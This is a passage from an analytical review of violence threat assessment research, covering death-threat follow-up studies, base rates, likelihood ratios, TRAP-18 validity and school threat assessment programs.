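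Approaching the official, the behavior that threat assessors prefer to watch, was a poor guide to violence in general. Of the people who had approached, 18% were later violent, compared with 17% of those who had stayed away. A scale of how far each person had moved along the pathway to violence did not reliably predict violence either, whereas threatening the official was a fairly good guide. These results aren't a fair test of the pathway model, because it is meant to detect planned attacks on a particular target and none occurred.

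Threats may have predicted violence here because of who makes them. People who made threats more often had juvenile records, earlier nonviolent offenses and problems with alcohol or drugs. A man who gets into fights and also threatens his probation officer may be showing the same temper in both. His threat would then be a sign of future violence even if he wasn't planning any.

### What followed threats to kill

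The main evidence that threats deserve more weight comes from *Threats to kill*, by Warren, Mullen and colleagues (2007). They identified all 668 adults whom the criminal courts of Victoria, Australia, convicted of threatening to kill in 1993 and 1994. They traced 613 of them and checked police records ten years later.

By then 44.4% had been convicted of further violence. Nineteen people (3%) had committed a homicide, and another eight had been convicted of attempted murder. Eighty-five (13.9%) had offended again against the person they originally threatened, and five of those victims died. Sixteen of the threateners killed themselves, and three were murdered.

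The 13.9% includes stalking and further death threats. If we count only killings, attempted murders, rapes and other assaults, and assume that nobody committed more than one of these, about 61 of the 613 threateners (10%) were violent toward the original victim. Even 10% is high if, as some of the literature claims, death threats do not predict violence. Warren and colleagues wrote that their results challenge this "comforting" view.

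The researchers estimated that the threateners' homicide rate was more than 100 times what would be expected by chance. But that compares them with people in general, and for 60% of them the threat was a relatively minor part of the conduct that had brought them to court. Someone convicted of assault and a threat might have gone on to commit more assaults even if he had never made the threat.

Warren and colleagues partly addressed this by separately examining 207 people who were in court mainly or only for the threat and did not go to prison. Of these, 33% were later convicted of violence, compared with about half of the unimprisoned people who had also committed more serious offenses. Homicide was about equally common in the two groups, and five of the 207 killed someone. So the violence wasn't confined to people whose threats had accompanied other crimes. The study had no group of similar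 offenders who had never threatened anyone, so it can't show how much the threat added to the risk.

The courts also see only some threats. In Victoria, a threat to kill is an offense only if it frightens the victim. Surveys in several countries suggest that about 30% of people who receive frightening or distressing threats tell the police. Victims are probably more likely to report a threat when they know the threatener means it, so the 44% would be too high for threats in general. But convictions miss a lot of violence that is never reported or proved, so the figure would be too low for this group.

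Of the people who had used public mental health services before the threat, 58% were violent afterward, compared with 36% of the rest. People who misused alcohol or drugs were also more likely to be violent. Among those who did not go to prison, people with no earlier convictions were at higher risk than people with a record, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in criminology. Eke and colleagues did not find this in Ontario. The finding needs confirming in another sample before anyone relies on it, but it suggests that a clean record is a poor reason to dismiss a threat.

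An older study found a similar rate of homicide. In the 1960s the psychiatrist J. M. MacDonald followed 100 patients referred to him after threats to kill. Five years later, according to Warren and colleagues, three had killed someone and four had killed themselves. The similarity is only weak confirmation of the Australian 3%, because three cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to above 8%, and MacDonald's follow-up was half as long.

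*No Idle Threat* (2019) reports an even higher rate of violence. It covers 236 people in the Australian civil psychiatric system whose threats appeared in incident reports. Violence followed 55% of the threats, and 64% of that violence occurred within 24 hours, so about a third of the threats were followed by violence within a day. Staff are presumably more likely to file a report when a patient threatens someone and then attacks than when he only threatens, which would raise the percentage. Many of these incidents were probably outbursts in which the threat and the violence occurred during the same quarrel. The study therefore supports taking an angry patient's threat seriously in the moment, but it reveals little about planned attacks.

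Almond and colleagues tried to exclude such outbursts by leaving out threats made immediately before a violent act. Their participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, said they had threatened a person, group or organization between 2015 and 2020. Of the eight warning behaviors, pathway behavior, an energy burst and novel aggression were the strongest predictors of later violence, each associated with roughly three times the odds. Leakage was not among the strongest predictors.

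This result supports the usual advice to investigate what a threatener does next, but it depends on people's own accounts of what they had done up to several years earlier. Someone who hit his neighbor may later remember what he did the week before as preparation. The researchers also had to discard 88 of the 345 responses because people gave inconsistent answers about their relationship to the victim. In an earlier analysis of the remaining 257 people, *Differentiating between harmless and harmful threats* (2025), Almond and Douglas found that past violence, recent substance use and feeling rejected by the victim also predicted violence.

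### The intimacy effect

Threat assessors often reconcile the studies of letters with the studies of death threats by citing the *intimacy effect*. The better a threatener and his target know each other, the more likely he is to carry out the threat. A man who threatens his former wife usually knows where she lives and when she gets home, and they may have been fighting for years. A stranger who writes to a senator has to find the senator and get past the guards, and he may lose interest before he manages either.

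Independent evidence links threats between intimates to violence. Deisinger (2023), in *Intimate Partner Violence Lethality Risk Factors*, lists a threat to harm the victim among the main risk factors for killing a partner, citing a 2020 review that pooled earlier studies. Warren and colleagues judged that research on stalkers was contradictory but on balance linked threats to violence. The role of rejection in Almond and Douglas's sample is also consistent with this link, since people seldom feel rejected by someone they have never met.

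The Australian convictions also fit the intimacy effect. Thirty-eight percent of the threats were to partners or relatives and 36% to acquaintances or coworkers. Only 6% were to strangers, and one person (0.2%) had threatened a public figure. Warren's study can't contradict what Dietz and Scalora found about Congress, because it includes almost nobody like the people they studied.

But the studies also measured different outcomes:

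| Study | Outcome | Result for people who threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Dietz and colleagues, Congress | Approach | Less likely than other writers |
| Dietz and colleagues, Hollywood | Approach | No difference |
| *An epidemiological assessment of problematic contacts to members of Congress* | Approach | Less likely than other subjects |
| Eke and colleagues | Approach | 15%, against 26% of others; could be chance |
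| Eke and colleagues | Violence against anyone, about 2 years | 26%, against 8% of others |
| Eke and colleagues | Violence against the same official, about 2 years | None in either group |
| Warren and colleagues | Conviction for violence against anyone, 10 years | 44%; no comparison group |
| Warren and colleagues | Any offense against the person threatened, 10 years | 13.9%; no comparison group |

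The findings that make threats look harmless mostly concern approaches, while the most alarming ones concern violence against anyone. The intimacy effect concerns harm to the person threatened, so it can't explain the considerable violence that threateners committed against other people. Only five of the 19 killers in Warren's study killed the person they had threatened.

The Ontario study is further evidence that intimacy doesn't fully explain the link between threats and violence. Two-thirds of the threats were to officials whom the threatener had never met or barely knew, yet the threateners were still about three times as likely as the others to commit violence. Their victims were partners, cellmates and men in bars. An officer who protects judges could correctly conclude that such a man is no danger to the judge and close the file, even though the man's girlfriend may be at considerable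 risk.

The lack of violence against the Ontario officials also does not show that threats to officials are less likely to lead to violence than threats to intimates. In Warren's study, about 10% of the threateners were violent toward the original victim over ten years, or about 2% every two years if the violence was spread evenly. At that rate, we would expect about one case among 47 threateners followed for two years, with about a 40% chance of no cases.

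The kind of threat differed too. Dietz and his colleagues studied people who wrote letters, whereas most of the Australians had spoken their threats and only five had sent them by letter. A person who threatens someone face to face is already close enough to hit him. Some of the apparent effect of intimacy may therefore be due to physical proximity, which would also apply to a stranger shouting at a politician in the street.

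The intimacy effect is probably real, given the research on partners, but these studies do not test it. Warren and colleagues did not report how often threats to partners led to violence compared with threats to strangers. A proper test would compare the two in one study, using the same definition of a threat and the same outcome.

### The caseload in 2026

The people who assess threats to public figures can't wait for that test. In July 2026, senior Secret Service officials said the agency had handled 10,000 threat-related cases involving the people it protects since the start of the year, according to ABC News' *'Off the charts'* (2026). That is nearly 50 new cases a day, and 40% more than the year before.

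By comparison, the Secret Service's assassination study found fewer than one attack or near-attack a year on people the agency protects. Even if such attacks are now ten times as common, nearly all of the 10,000 cases must involve people who would never attempt one. Investigators who treated everyone who makes a threat as a hunter would have no time left for people who worry others without threatening anyone.

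Threats to the courts have risen over a longer period. The Marshals Service received about 650 threats and inappropriate communications in the year before *Judging Threats* appeared. It assessed 1,111 reported threats in fiscal year 2006, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, and responded to 1,370 complaints in 2012, according to Eke and colleagues. These counts may not cover exactly the same things. Part of any increase could also come from better reporting or the ease of sending a threat online, so a growing caseload doesn't necessarily mean there are more would-be attackers.

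The Secret Service officials told reporters that many of the 2026 threats came from people with mental illness, and that mental health commitments had increased tenfold from the previous year. Commitment may prevent some attacks, and it may help people who would otherwise have harmed themselves, as several of MacDonald's patients did.

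## Hindsight, base rates and comparison groups

A warning sign helps identify attackers only if it is more common among them than among people who never attack. Studies of attackers alone measure only the first rate. A few researchers have looked at both, either by comparing attackers with people who worried the authorities but did no harm, or by asking the general public about the same signs. In their small samples, planning and preparation were more common among the attackers, but direct threats were not.

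### Choosing cases by their outcome

The Secret Service chose the people in its study of assassins because they had attacked or come close to attacking, a method statisticians call *selection on the outcome*. The study left out people who prepared and then gave up, so every warning sign it recorded seems to lead to violence.

Broad definitions make this worse. Widening the definition of a sign can only raise the percentage of attackers who show it, and without a comparison group nobody can see how much the percentage rises among everyone else. Suppose that 60% of school attackers and 2% of other students have told someone they intend to attack. If researchers also count angry remarks and violent drawings, the two shares might rise to 95% and 30%. The new figure for attackers looks more impressive, but attackers would be only about three times as likely as other students to show the broad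 sign, compared with 30 times for the narrow one.

Successful prevention also changes the sample of attackers. The more often police stop people who show a warning sign, the less common that sign is among the remaining attackers, and the weaker it looks. This can happen with preparation as well as threats. Suppose that 100 people intend to attack, 90 of them prepare in ways that others notice, and the police stop 60 of those 90. Of the 40 who go on to attack, 30 (75%) prepared visibly, compared with 90% if nobody had intervened.

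### Knowing how the story ended

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of events that most of them knew little about, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some readers how the episode had ended, giving different groups different endings. He then asked how likely each possible ending had been, judging from the account. Readers tended to rate whichever ending they had heard as more likely, and to give more weight to the facts pointing toward it. They did much the same when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the ending.

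This tendency, *hindsight bias*, can affect anyone who codes the file of a known attacker. Suppose a student tells a friend he won't need to study for Friday's exam. A coder who knows that the student shot a teacher on Thursday may record the remark as leakage, while a coder who knows that he dropped the course will record nothing. One remedy would be to give coders only the part of each file that predates the attack and mix in files on people who never attacked.

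Investigators also look harder at attackers. Suppose half of all attackers, and half of the harmless people police have investigated, once told a friend they wanted to hurt someone. After an attack, detectives interview everybody and uncover 90% of these remarks. In the harmless cases, they close the file quickly and uncover only 20%. The records will show the remark for 45% of attackers and 10% of the others, so it will seem useful for telling the two groups apart even though it is equally common in both.

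Missing records can distort a comparison in the other direction. When press reports didn't mention a sign, Meloy and Amman's reviewers had to decide whether that meant "no" or "unknown." Studies that use a longer list of signs have the same problem. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviews one such study, by Brugh and colleagues, in which raters used public information to apply the 18 signs of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18) to 77 lone-actor terrorism cases. On average, they had to leave half of the signs unscored.

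The gaps were larger for the European cases than for the American ones:

| Average number of the 18 signs | European cases | American cases |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| Missing | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Absent (the remainder) | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The raters could mark only about two signs as absent in either group, so nearly all of the gap in signs present came from missing information. Everyone in the study had taken part in an attack or belonged to a terrorist group, but significantly fewer of the Europeans qualified for active monitoring under the TRAP-18's rules. An assessor who treats missing information as evidence that a sign is absent will underrate people about whom little has been written.

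### The likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* measures how useful a sign is. It is the share of attackers who show the sign divided by the share of other people who show it. If 80% of attackers and 10% of others show a sign, its ratio is 8. A ratio of 1 means the sign carries no information, and a ratio below 1 means people who show it are less likely than others to attack.

The ratio tells an assessor how much to change an estimate that starts from the base rate. In a population of *N* people, let *p* be the share who attack, *a* the share of attackers who show the sign, and *b* the share of everyone else who shows it. The number of attackers with the sign is *N* × *p* × *a*, and the number of other people with it is *N* × (1 − *p*) × *b*. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a person with the sign will attack:

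odds with the sign = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [*a* ÷ *b*]

The first bracket is the odds of attack before anyone knew about the sign, and the second is the likelihood ratio. So a sign with a ratio of 8 multiplies the odds by eight, whatever they were to begin with.

Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 attacks. A population of a million will then include 100 attackers, 80 of whom show the sign, and 999,900 other people, 99,990 of whom show it. A person with the sign therefore has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of being an attacker (80 in 100,070). That is about eight times the chance for the population as a whole, but police who followed up everyone with the sign would investigate about 1,250 people for each attacker they found.

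A second sign with a ratio of 8 would raise the chance to about 1 in 157 if the two signs were independent both among attackers and among everyone else. Signs are seldom independent, however. Someone who researches a target is also more likely to get a weapon, and someone who is angry is more likely to say violent things, so a second sign usually raises the chance less than it would if the signs were independent.

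A sign can have a high ratio even if few attackers show it. In the hypothetical city described earlier, only 10% of attackers had made a threat, but a threat had a ratio of about 10, which makes it slightly stronger evidence than the sign that 80% of attackers showed.

The ratio also depends on who the "others" are. Violent talk may be rare among all students but very common among those reported to the police, because it is often the reason for the report. The same sign can then have a high ratio against the first group and a ratio near 1 against the second.

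### School shooters and other students of concern

*Some Warning Behaviors Discriminate Between School Shooters and Other Students of Concern* (Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2014) offers the clearest comparison for schools and tests all eight warning behaviors. It compares 31 students who had alarmed people but had no serious intention of attacking with all nine students and former students who attacked a German secondary school with a lethal weapon between 1999 and 2010. After several school shootings, the German authorities had taken almost every worrying incident to court as a deterrent. The researchers found such incidents in news reports and then obtained the court and police files.

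The last column below is the likelihood ratio, calculated from the published counts.

| Warning behavior | School shooters | Other students | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | 9 of 9 | 2 of 31 | 15.5 |
| Fixation | 8 of 8 | 5 of 31 | 6.2 |
| Identification | 9 of 9 | 3 of 31 | 10.3 |
| Novel aggression | 5 of 9 | 1 of 31 | 17.2 |
| Energy burst | 2 of 9 | 0 of 31 | No finite value |
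| Last resort | 7 of 9 | 0 of 31 | No finite value |
| Leakage | 9 of 9 | 28 of 31 | 1.1 |
| Direct threat | 1 of 9 | 12 of 31 | 0.3 |

Direct threats were more common among the harmless students, but the sample was so small that the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Leakage was nearly universal in both groups. The other six behaviors were all significantly more common among the shooters, though energy burst only barely so. Threat assessors would have predicted this result, which is the best evidence from schools that preparation separates attackers from people who only talk.

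The ratios are probably too high, though, partly because of how the researchers chose the harmless students. They left out anyone whom the police or an expert had judged even mildly likely to be violent, and anyone whom an intervention might have stopped, such as a student whose weapons the police had confiscated. A student with a stock of weapons would have shown pathway behavior. Meloy and colleagues made these exclusions deliberately, to get the sharpest possible contrast, but they removed the cases that are hardest for an assessor to judge.

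Carrying out an attack counts as pathway behavior, so the perfect score for pathway behavior is also less impressive than it looks: every attacker shows it by definition. The informative figure is the 2 of 31 in the comparison group, and with so few students the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%. At 21%, the ratio would be below 5 instead of 15.5. The ratio for novel aggression depends on a single student in the comparison group.

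The coders knew which students had become shooters and settled on their codes by discussion, so hindsight may have influenced how they coded both groups. Judging whether a student was fixated or saw himself as a warrior takes interpretation, and it is easier to conclude that a boy saw himself as a warrior when the coder knows he later shot his teachers.

The results for leakage and threats are distorted in the opposite direction. Most of the 31 students had come to attention because of something they said or wrote, which made a high rate of leakage or threats almost certain, as Meloy and colleagues acknowledge. Their study shows that leakage does not help to rank students already reported for it, but leakage may still be informative about students in general. If only 1% of all students said such things and every shooter did, the ratio would be 100.

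### Tests of the TRAP-18

Researchers have made more comparisons using the TRAP-18, which Reid Meloy developed for assessing possible terrorists. It combines the eight warning behaviors with ten characteristics that have usually been present for longer, including a personal grievance, an ideology that justifies violence, a thwarted career and a history of mental disorder. Guldimann and Meloy (2020), in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, write that the assessor marks each item as present or absent. Someone with a cluster of the longer-standing characteristics and no warning behavior needs monitoring. Any warning behavior calls for active management, which may include interviewing the person and his family, checking records and planning for the safety of others.

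In one test, Meloy and several coauthors compared 33 terrorist attackers in North America with 23 people who had raised national security concerns and whom the authorities had managed without an attack. The attackers more often showed pathway behavior, identification, energy burst and last resort, but they less often made direct threats. The difference in threats may again reflect how people entered the comparison group, since someone who threatens an official is more likely to become a subject of concern.

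Intervention complicates the first finding. If the authorities spoke to a man while he was still complaining about his grievance, he may never have reached the point of buying a weapon or growing desperate. The attackers had more time to show late signs because nobody had stopped them. Some of the 23 might also have attacked if left alone, in which case they belong in neither group.

Even in this sample, the total number of signs did little to distinguish attackers from non-attackers. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues calculated a correlation of only 0.21 between the total and being an attacker, using average scores from a later analysis of the same 56 people. This correlation could be due to chance. Some signs were more common among the attackers and others among the non-attackers, so adding them together hid much of the difference.

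Challacombe and Lucas, who did not develop the instrument, tested it on 58 American "sovereign citizens," members of a movement that rejects government authority. Thirty had committed violent or dangerous acts and 28 had committed nonviolent crimes. According to Guldimann and Meloy, pathway behavior, identification, leakage and last resort were associated with violence. The total score put 76% of the people in the right group, whereas calling everyone violent would have been right 52% of the time. If the score was equally accurate for both groups, its likelihood ratio was about 3. In a population where 1 person in 10,000 attacks, someone the score classified as violent would then have only about a 1 in 3,200 chance of attacking.

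| Comparison | Warning behaviors more common in the violent group | Leakage | Direct threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 German school shooters and 31 other students | Pathway, fixation, identification, novel aggression, energy burst, last resort | No real difference | 11% against 39%; could be chance |
| 33 terrorist attackers and 23 managed people of concern | Pathway, identification, energy burst, last resort | No clear difference | Less common among attackers |
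| 30 violent and 28 nonviolent sovereign citizens | Pathway, identification, leakage, last resort | More common in the violent group | No clear difference |

Pathway behavior, identification and last resort were more common in the violent group in all three studies, but direct threats were not more common in any of them. Leakage helped distinguish violent from nonviolent people only among the sovereign citizens, perhaps because courts had prosecuted many of the nonviolent ones for offenses such as fraud, so their inclusion in the study didn't depend on what they had said.

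Energy burst distinguishes attackers from non-attackers less consistently than some recent work suggests, and the evidence doesn't support treating it as a reliable warning sign. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a 2026 case study whose third author developed the TRAP-18, lists it among four behaviors that separated the two groups in multiple studies, and cites the sovereign-citizen test in support. But *Beyond binary* (2024), a comparison of roles in terrorism, reports that energy burst and novel aggression were negatively related to violence in that test.

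Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues pooled four studies that tested total scores in a combined 238 people. The average correlation between a person's score and whether they had been violent was 0.62, with individual results from 0.21 to 0.82. The highest came from a study of 44 people, only two of whom had committed extremist violence. Both scored above all the others, which would rarely happen by chance, but two cases are too few to establish how well the instrument would perform elsewhere.

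The pooled figure is suspiciously high. The same reviewers give correlations of only about 0.4 to 0.5 for well-established instruments that assess the risk of violence among psychiatric patients and offenders, which researchers have tested far more thoroughly. The most likely explanation is that in all four TRAP-18 studies, the researchers already knew who had been violent. The reviewers call the validity "postdictive" because nobody had scored a group of people first and then waited to see what they did.

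They also point to a financial interest. A company sells the TRAP-18, and the instrument's developer, who may receive royalties, is an author of most of the studies that test it. In the wider field, studies by an instrument's developers tend to report better results than independent ones. Guldimann and Meloy also call for more independent research. The sovereign-citizen study was independent and still found an association, which is some reassurance.

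The review appeared in December 2025 but covers studies only through 2021. The newest test of the eight warning behaviors, Almond and colleagues' 2026 survey, again found the most support for pathway behavior. But everyone in the survey had made a threat, so it can't show whether making a threat is linked to posing one.

### Plots that somebody stopped

People who planned an attack but failed to carry it out are another possible comparison group. In a 2021 Secret Service study of averted school attacks, plots were usually discovered because other people, often students, reported what a plotter had said or done. These cases show that people do sometimes act on warnings and that reporting can work, which someone who read only about completed attacks might doubt.

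Comparing averted plots with completed attacks can't show which signs separate dangerous students from harmless ones, because the plotters were dangerous too, or at least the police thought so. Studies of averted plots also overstate how much plotters reveal. A plot can be foiled only if someone learns of it, so plotters who kept quiet appear in the sample only if something else exposed them. A student who planned an attack, told nobody and changed his mind does not appear in any study.

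A comparison of lone-actor terrorists by Meloy and the criminologist Paul Gill illustrates the effect. They examined 67 people who completed an attack and 44 whom the police stopped. Guldimann and Meloy report that pathway behavior was detectable beforehand in 93% of the foiled cases and 72% of the completed ones. In this sample, people who were visibly preparing were less likely to complete an attack, probably because their preparations helped the police to stop them. Guldimann and Meloy are more cautious, and say that luck, stealth or poor intelligence work could each account for the gap.

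Some other differences fit the same explanation. People who completed their attacks were less involved in online communities of like-minded people, and more often had no history of a lasting sexual relationship. They had fewer people around who might notice and report something. Isolation may therefore make an attack harder to stop without making anyone more likely to plan one, and a researcher who studied only completed attacks could mistake isolation for a cause of attacks.

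### How common the signs are among ordinary people

The right comparison group for finding attackers in the general population is everybody else. In *The Base Rate Study*, Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 in Britain, the United States and Western Europe. They asked about signs from an existing database of 125 lone-actor terrorists who had carried out or planned attacks between 1990 and 2015.

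People may not admit to violent thoughts in a survey, so the researchers tried an indirect method. They asked one group how many statements on a list applied to them, but not which ones, and gave a second group the same list plus one sensitive statement. The difference between the two averages should equal the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. For 17 of the 25 sensitive statements, however, the average was no higher in the group with the longer list. The estimated share of people who had talked with extremists online was minus 40%. The researchers instead used the answers of 706 people they had asked directly.

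Those answers limit how useful each sign could be. Even if every attacker showed a sign, its likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 divided by the share of other people who show it. The last column below applies that limit to a population in which 1 person in 10,000 attacks.

| Sign | Share of the public | Highest possible ratio | Highest possible chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged with an extremist group's propaganda | 19.6% | 5 | 1 in 1,960 |
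| Expressed a desire to hurt others | 12.8% | 8 | 1 in 1,280 |
| Searched online for extremist material | 7.1% | 14 | 1 in 710 |
| Had access to a stockpile of weapons | 3.3% | 30 | 1 in 330 |

Terrorists were significantly more likely than the public to have expressed a desire to hurt others or to have had access to a stockpile of weapons, so both signs are informative. But roughly one in eight members of the public said they had expressed such a desire, so looking for it could not identify attackers even if every attacker had expressed one. Fewer people report access to a stockpile, so that sign could identify attackers more accurately, which is a reason to watch what people do. It would still flag at least 330 people for each attacker.

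The survey had no question about whether respondents had made a direct threat, so it can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for threats. However, 7.8% of respondents had seen or heard someone directly threaten extremist violence. A single threat can have many witnesses, especially online, so the share of people who make such threats may be far smaller.

These figures are rough. The respondents belonged to a paid online panel and did not represent the public, and some may have hidden embarrassing answers. Others probably read the questions loosely. Nearly a quarter said they were aware of another person's extremist ideology, and 3.7% of the whole sample said that this person had committed extremist violence. The second figure is hard to believe if they meant people they knew, though some may have been thinking of someone in the news.

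Surprisingly, members of the public surveyed also reported more recent stresses than were recorded for the terrorists, an average of 5.3 against 3.2. These included broken promises, money troubles and being ignored by someone important to them. Clemmow and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to missing information, since the terrorist data came from court papers and news stories, and journalists rarely report something as minor as a friend's broken promise. The terrorists did not necessarily have easier lives. But stress is very common among people who never attack anyone, so an assessor who finds it in someone's life learns little about whether that person will attack.

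### Ranking people whom someone has already reported

Defenders of threat assessment reply that their aim is to prevent attacks, not to predict them. Allely and Wicks (2022) take this position in *The Feasibility and Utility of the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*. Guldimann and Meloy, writing early in the coronavirus pandemic, compared the approach to protecting people with known risk factors without trying to predict which of them would fall ill. On this view, the base rate in the whole population is irrelevant because threat assessors decide how to divide their time among people someone has already reported, rather than searching the whole population.

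The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Suppose that a unit receives reports on 1,000 people a year, 10 of whom would attack if nobody intervened. As before, 80% of the would-be attackers and 10% of the others show a certain sign. The unit would find the sign in 107 people, of whom eight, or about 1 in 13, would attack. Two of the other 893 would attack, or about 1 in 450. Concentrating on the 107 is a good use of the unit's time, although 99 of them would not attack and the unit might miss two attackers. The same sign was useless for searching a population in which 1 person in 10,000 attacks.

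This reply deals with the low base rate but not with the likelihood ratio. The sign helps the unit only if the ratio is about 8 among people who have been reported, and neither a study of attackers nor a survey of the public can establish that. The evidence has to come from comparisons such as the German one, which included nine shooters. In that study the ratio for leakage was 1.1, so ranking students by whether they had leaked would have worked hardly better than picking students at random.

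The TRAP-18 was not designed for schools, but it includes the same eight warning behaviors, and under its rule any one of them is enough to call for active management. At least 28 of the 31 harmless German students would have qualified, because they had leaked. A rule that gives priority to nine in ten harmless people saves a busy unit little time. Giving priority to people who show pathway behavior, identification or last resort would fit the evidence better.

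Assessors also have to agree on what they see. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues describe a test of another instrument, the ERG22+, in which two experienced researchers agreed almost perfectly across 50 cases, scoring 0.93 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When 33 trained practitioners rated two cases, their agreement was only 0.47 for one and 0.59 for the other. A person's ranking may therefore depend on who assesses him. The reviewers found no study that checked whether practitioners' overall judgments using such instruments, for example low, moderate or high risk, match what people later do.

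The best test would score people when someone first reports them and then follow them for some years. A unit with 1,000 reports a year might expect ten attacks from a year's caseload if it never intervened, which is barely enough to analyze. But a responsible unit would intervene, and if it prevented most of the attacks, the people it had correctly ranked as most dangerous would look like false alarms.

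## Trials and outcome studies of threat assessment programs

School programs come closest to following people from the first report onward, because many teams rate how serious each threat is and later record whether the student tried to carry it out. Teams sort threats moderately well, but no study has shown that threat assessment prevents killings. In one randomized trial, schools that used it suspended about half as many of the students who made threats as control schools did.

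### The Virginia guidelines

Dewey Cornell and his colleagues at the University of Virginia developed their guidelines in 2001, after the FBI and the Secret Service had studied school shootings. Cornell (2020) explains in *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)* that schools couldn't simply copy the police method, because young people often make threats they don't mean and a school still has to educate the student afterward. A typical team has an administrator, a police officer and a mental health professional, but an administrator can settle a simple case alone.

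The team works through up to five steps:

1. It interviews the student, the intended victim and any witnesses, and writes down exactly what the student said or did. If the student neither expressed nor showed an intent to harm anyone, the team records that there was no threat.
2. It asks whether the threat is *transient*, meaning a joke, a figure of speech or a burst of anger with no lasting intent to harm. If the student gives a convincing explanation or apology, the assessment ends here.
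3. If the team can't resolve the threat this way, or isn't sure, it treats the threat as *substantive*, meaning that the student may still intend harm. It takes precautions, warns the intended victim and tries to settle the conflict. A threat to hit or fight someone counts as "serious," and the assessment usually ends here.
4. A threat to kill, rape or badly injure someone with a weapon counts as "very serious." A mental health professional interviews the student, the police look for planning and preparation, and the team writes a safety plan.
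5. The team puts the plan into effect, stays in contact with the student and changes the plan if it isn't working.

*Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment and How It Works* (Cornell, 2025) illustrates the categories with a boy named Ben, who reportedly said he was going to kill a classmate, Caleb. If Ben was talking about a video game, there was no threat. If he was angry about a basketball game and is now sorry, the threat was transient. If he says he won't kill anyone but expects a fight if Caleb keeps taunting him, the threat is serious. If he denies saying anything, but the school's police officer reports that the boys belong to rival gangs and that Ben is rumored to have a gun, the team should treat the threat as very serious.

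As with the tenant and the film actor, the team has to classify the same reported words differently depending on what else it learns. Even a substantive threat may be only a threat to punch someone, which matters when interpreting the outcome figures.

### How many students carry out their threats

In two early field tests, school teams handled about 400 threats, and Cornell reports no violent outcomes. Virginia made threat assessment teams mandatory in 2013. *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* (Cornell and Maeng, 2020) analyzed 1,865 threats against other people from the 2014–15 school year. The teams judged about a third serious. Students tried to carry out 62 (3%), and staff stopped 49 of those attempts. The other 13 were mostly fights or assaults, and none caused a serious injury. Each school could submit at most five cases, including its most serious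 and its least serious, so the sample was not random.

Florida's figures are much higher. The University of Virginia (2023) collected 23,135 cases from the 2021–22 school year, about one for every 110 students. Teams classified 18% as no threat, 64% as transient, 13% as serious and 5% as very serious. Schools did not record an outcome for 38% of cases. The table covers cases with both a classification and an outcome.

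| Team's classification | Cases | Attempted but stopped | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 2,957 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Transient | 8,667 | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Serious substantive | 2,026 | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Very serious substantive | 695 | 21.4% | 12.5% |

Students tried to carry out about a third of the threats that teams judged substantive and 8% of those judged transient, so the teams' judgments helped predict attempts. Teams had judged 54% of the cases that led to an attempt to be substantive, compared with 14% of the cases that did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.8. The true ratio could be higher, because teams try hardest to prevent violence in the cases they call substantive.

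On the other hand, 45% of the attacks that students carried out came from cases that teams had classified as transient or no threat. Some of these may be recording errors. The researchers suspect that some schools counted fights that took place before the assessment, and one district supplied 138 of the 312 transient threats that students carried out. In other cases, the team may have thought it had settled a quarrel that later resumed.

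Schools reported 33 serious injuries, meaning a broken bone or a hospital visit, in more than 14,000 cases. They gave injury details for only about 60% of the attacks, so the real number is probably higher.

Newer data from other states resemble Florida's. *Violence following a threat assessment* (2026) covers 2,349 cases at 166 schools in five states and reports 234 attacks (10%), seven of which caused serious injury. According to a review by Daviess (2026) in *BTAM*, the 234 include 57 attacks that someone stopped before they happened, which leaves 177 (7.5%) that students carried out.

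Daviess writes that teams correctly identified most of the students who later attempted violence, and takes this as a sign that the method is highly effective. The Florida figure was 54%, only slightly more than half. An accurate classification also doesn't show that the team's response worked.

Teams also don't always agree on the classification. Cornell reports that raters in a study of 844 Virginia cases agreed 70% of the time on whether a threat was transient or substantive, with a score of 0.53 after correction for chance agreement. Substantive threats were 36 times as likely as transient ones to lead to an attempt, but there were only about 21 attempts. In the much larger Florida sample, they were about four times as likely.

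### The trial of 2012

The only randomized trial took place in a Virginia school district with about 32,000 students. *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) describes how researchers randomly assigned 20 of the district's 40 schools to receive training, while the other 20 waited a year. During that year, staff identified 201 students who had made threats, almost equally divided between the two groups.

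| Response to the student | Trained schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling | 56% | 25% |
| Meeting with parents | 75% | 55% |
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% |
| Transfer to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |

The differences are large and remained after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the threat and the student's sex, race and school level. The training encourages staff to counsel students and avoid suspending them, so the trial mainly shows that staff followed it. This still benefits students who would otherwise have missed weeks of school.

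Only seven of the 201 students carried out their threats, so the researchers did not compare violence between the groups. Even if six of the seven had attended untrained schools, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

Schools using the guidelines also had better outcomes in larger comparisons, but schools chose whether to adopt the guidelines. In 2010–11, the 971 Virginia schools using them had 19% fewer long-term suspensions than the 824 others. Principals who dislike suspending students may be more likely to adopt the guidelines. In an earlier study, bullying infractions at 23 high schools fell from 5.3 to 1.1 per 1,000 students after the schools adopted the guidelines. The comparison schools started at 1.2, so some of that fall may have been a return to normal after a bad year.

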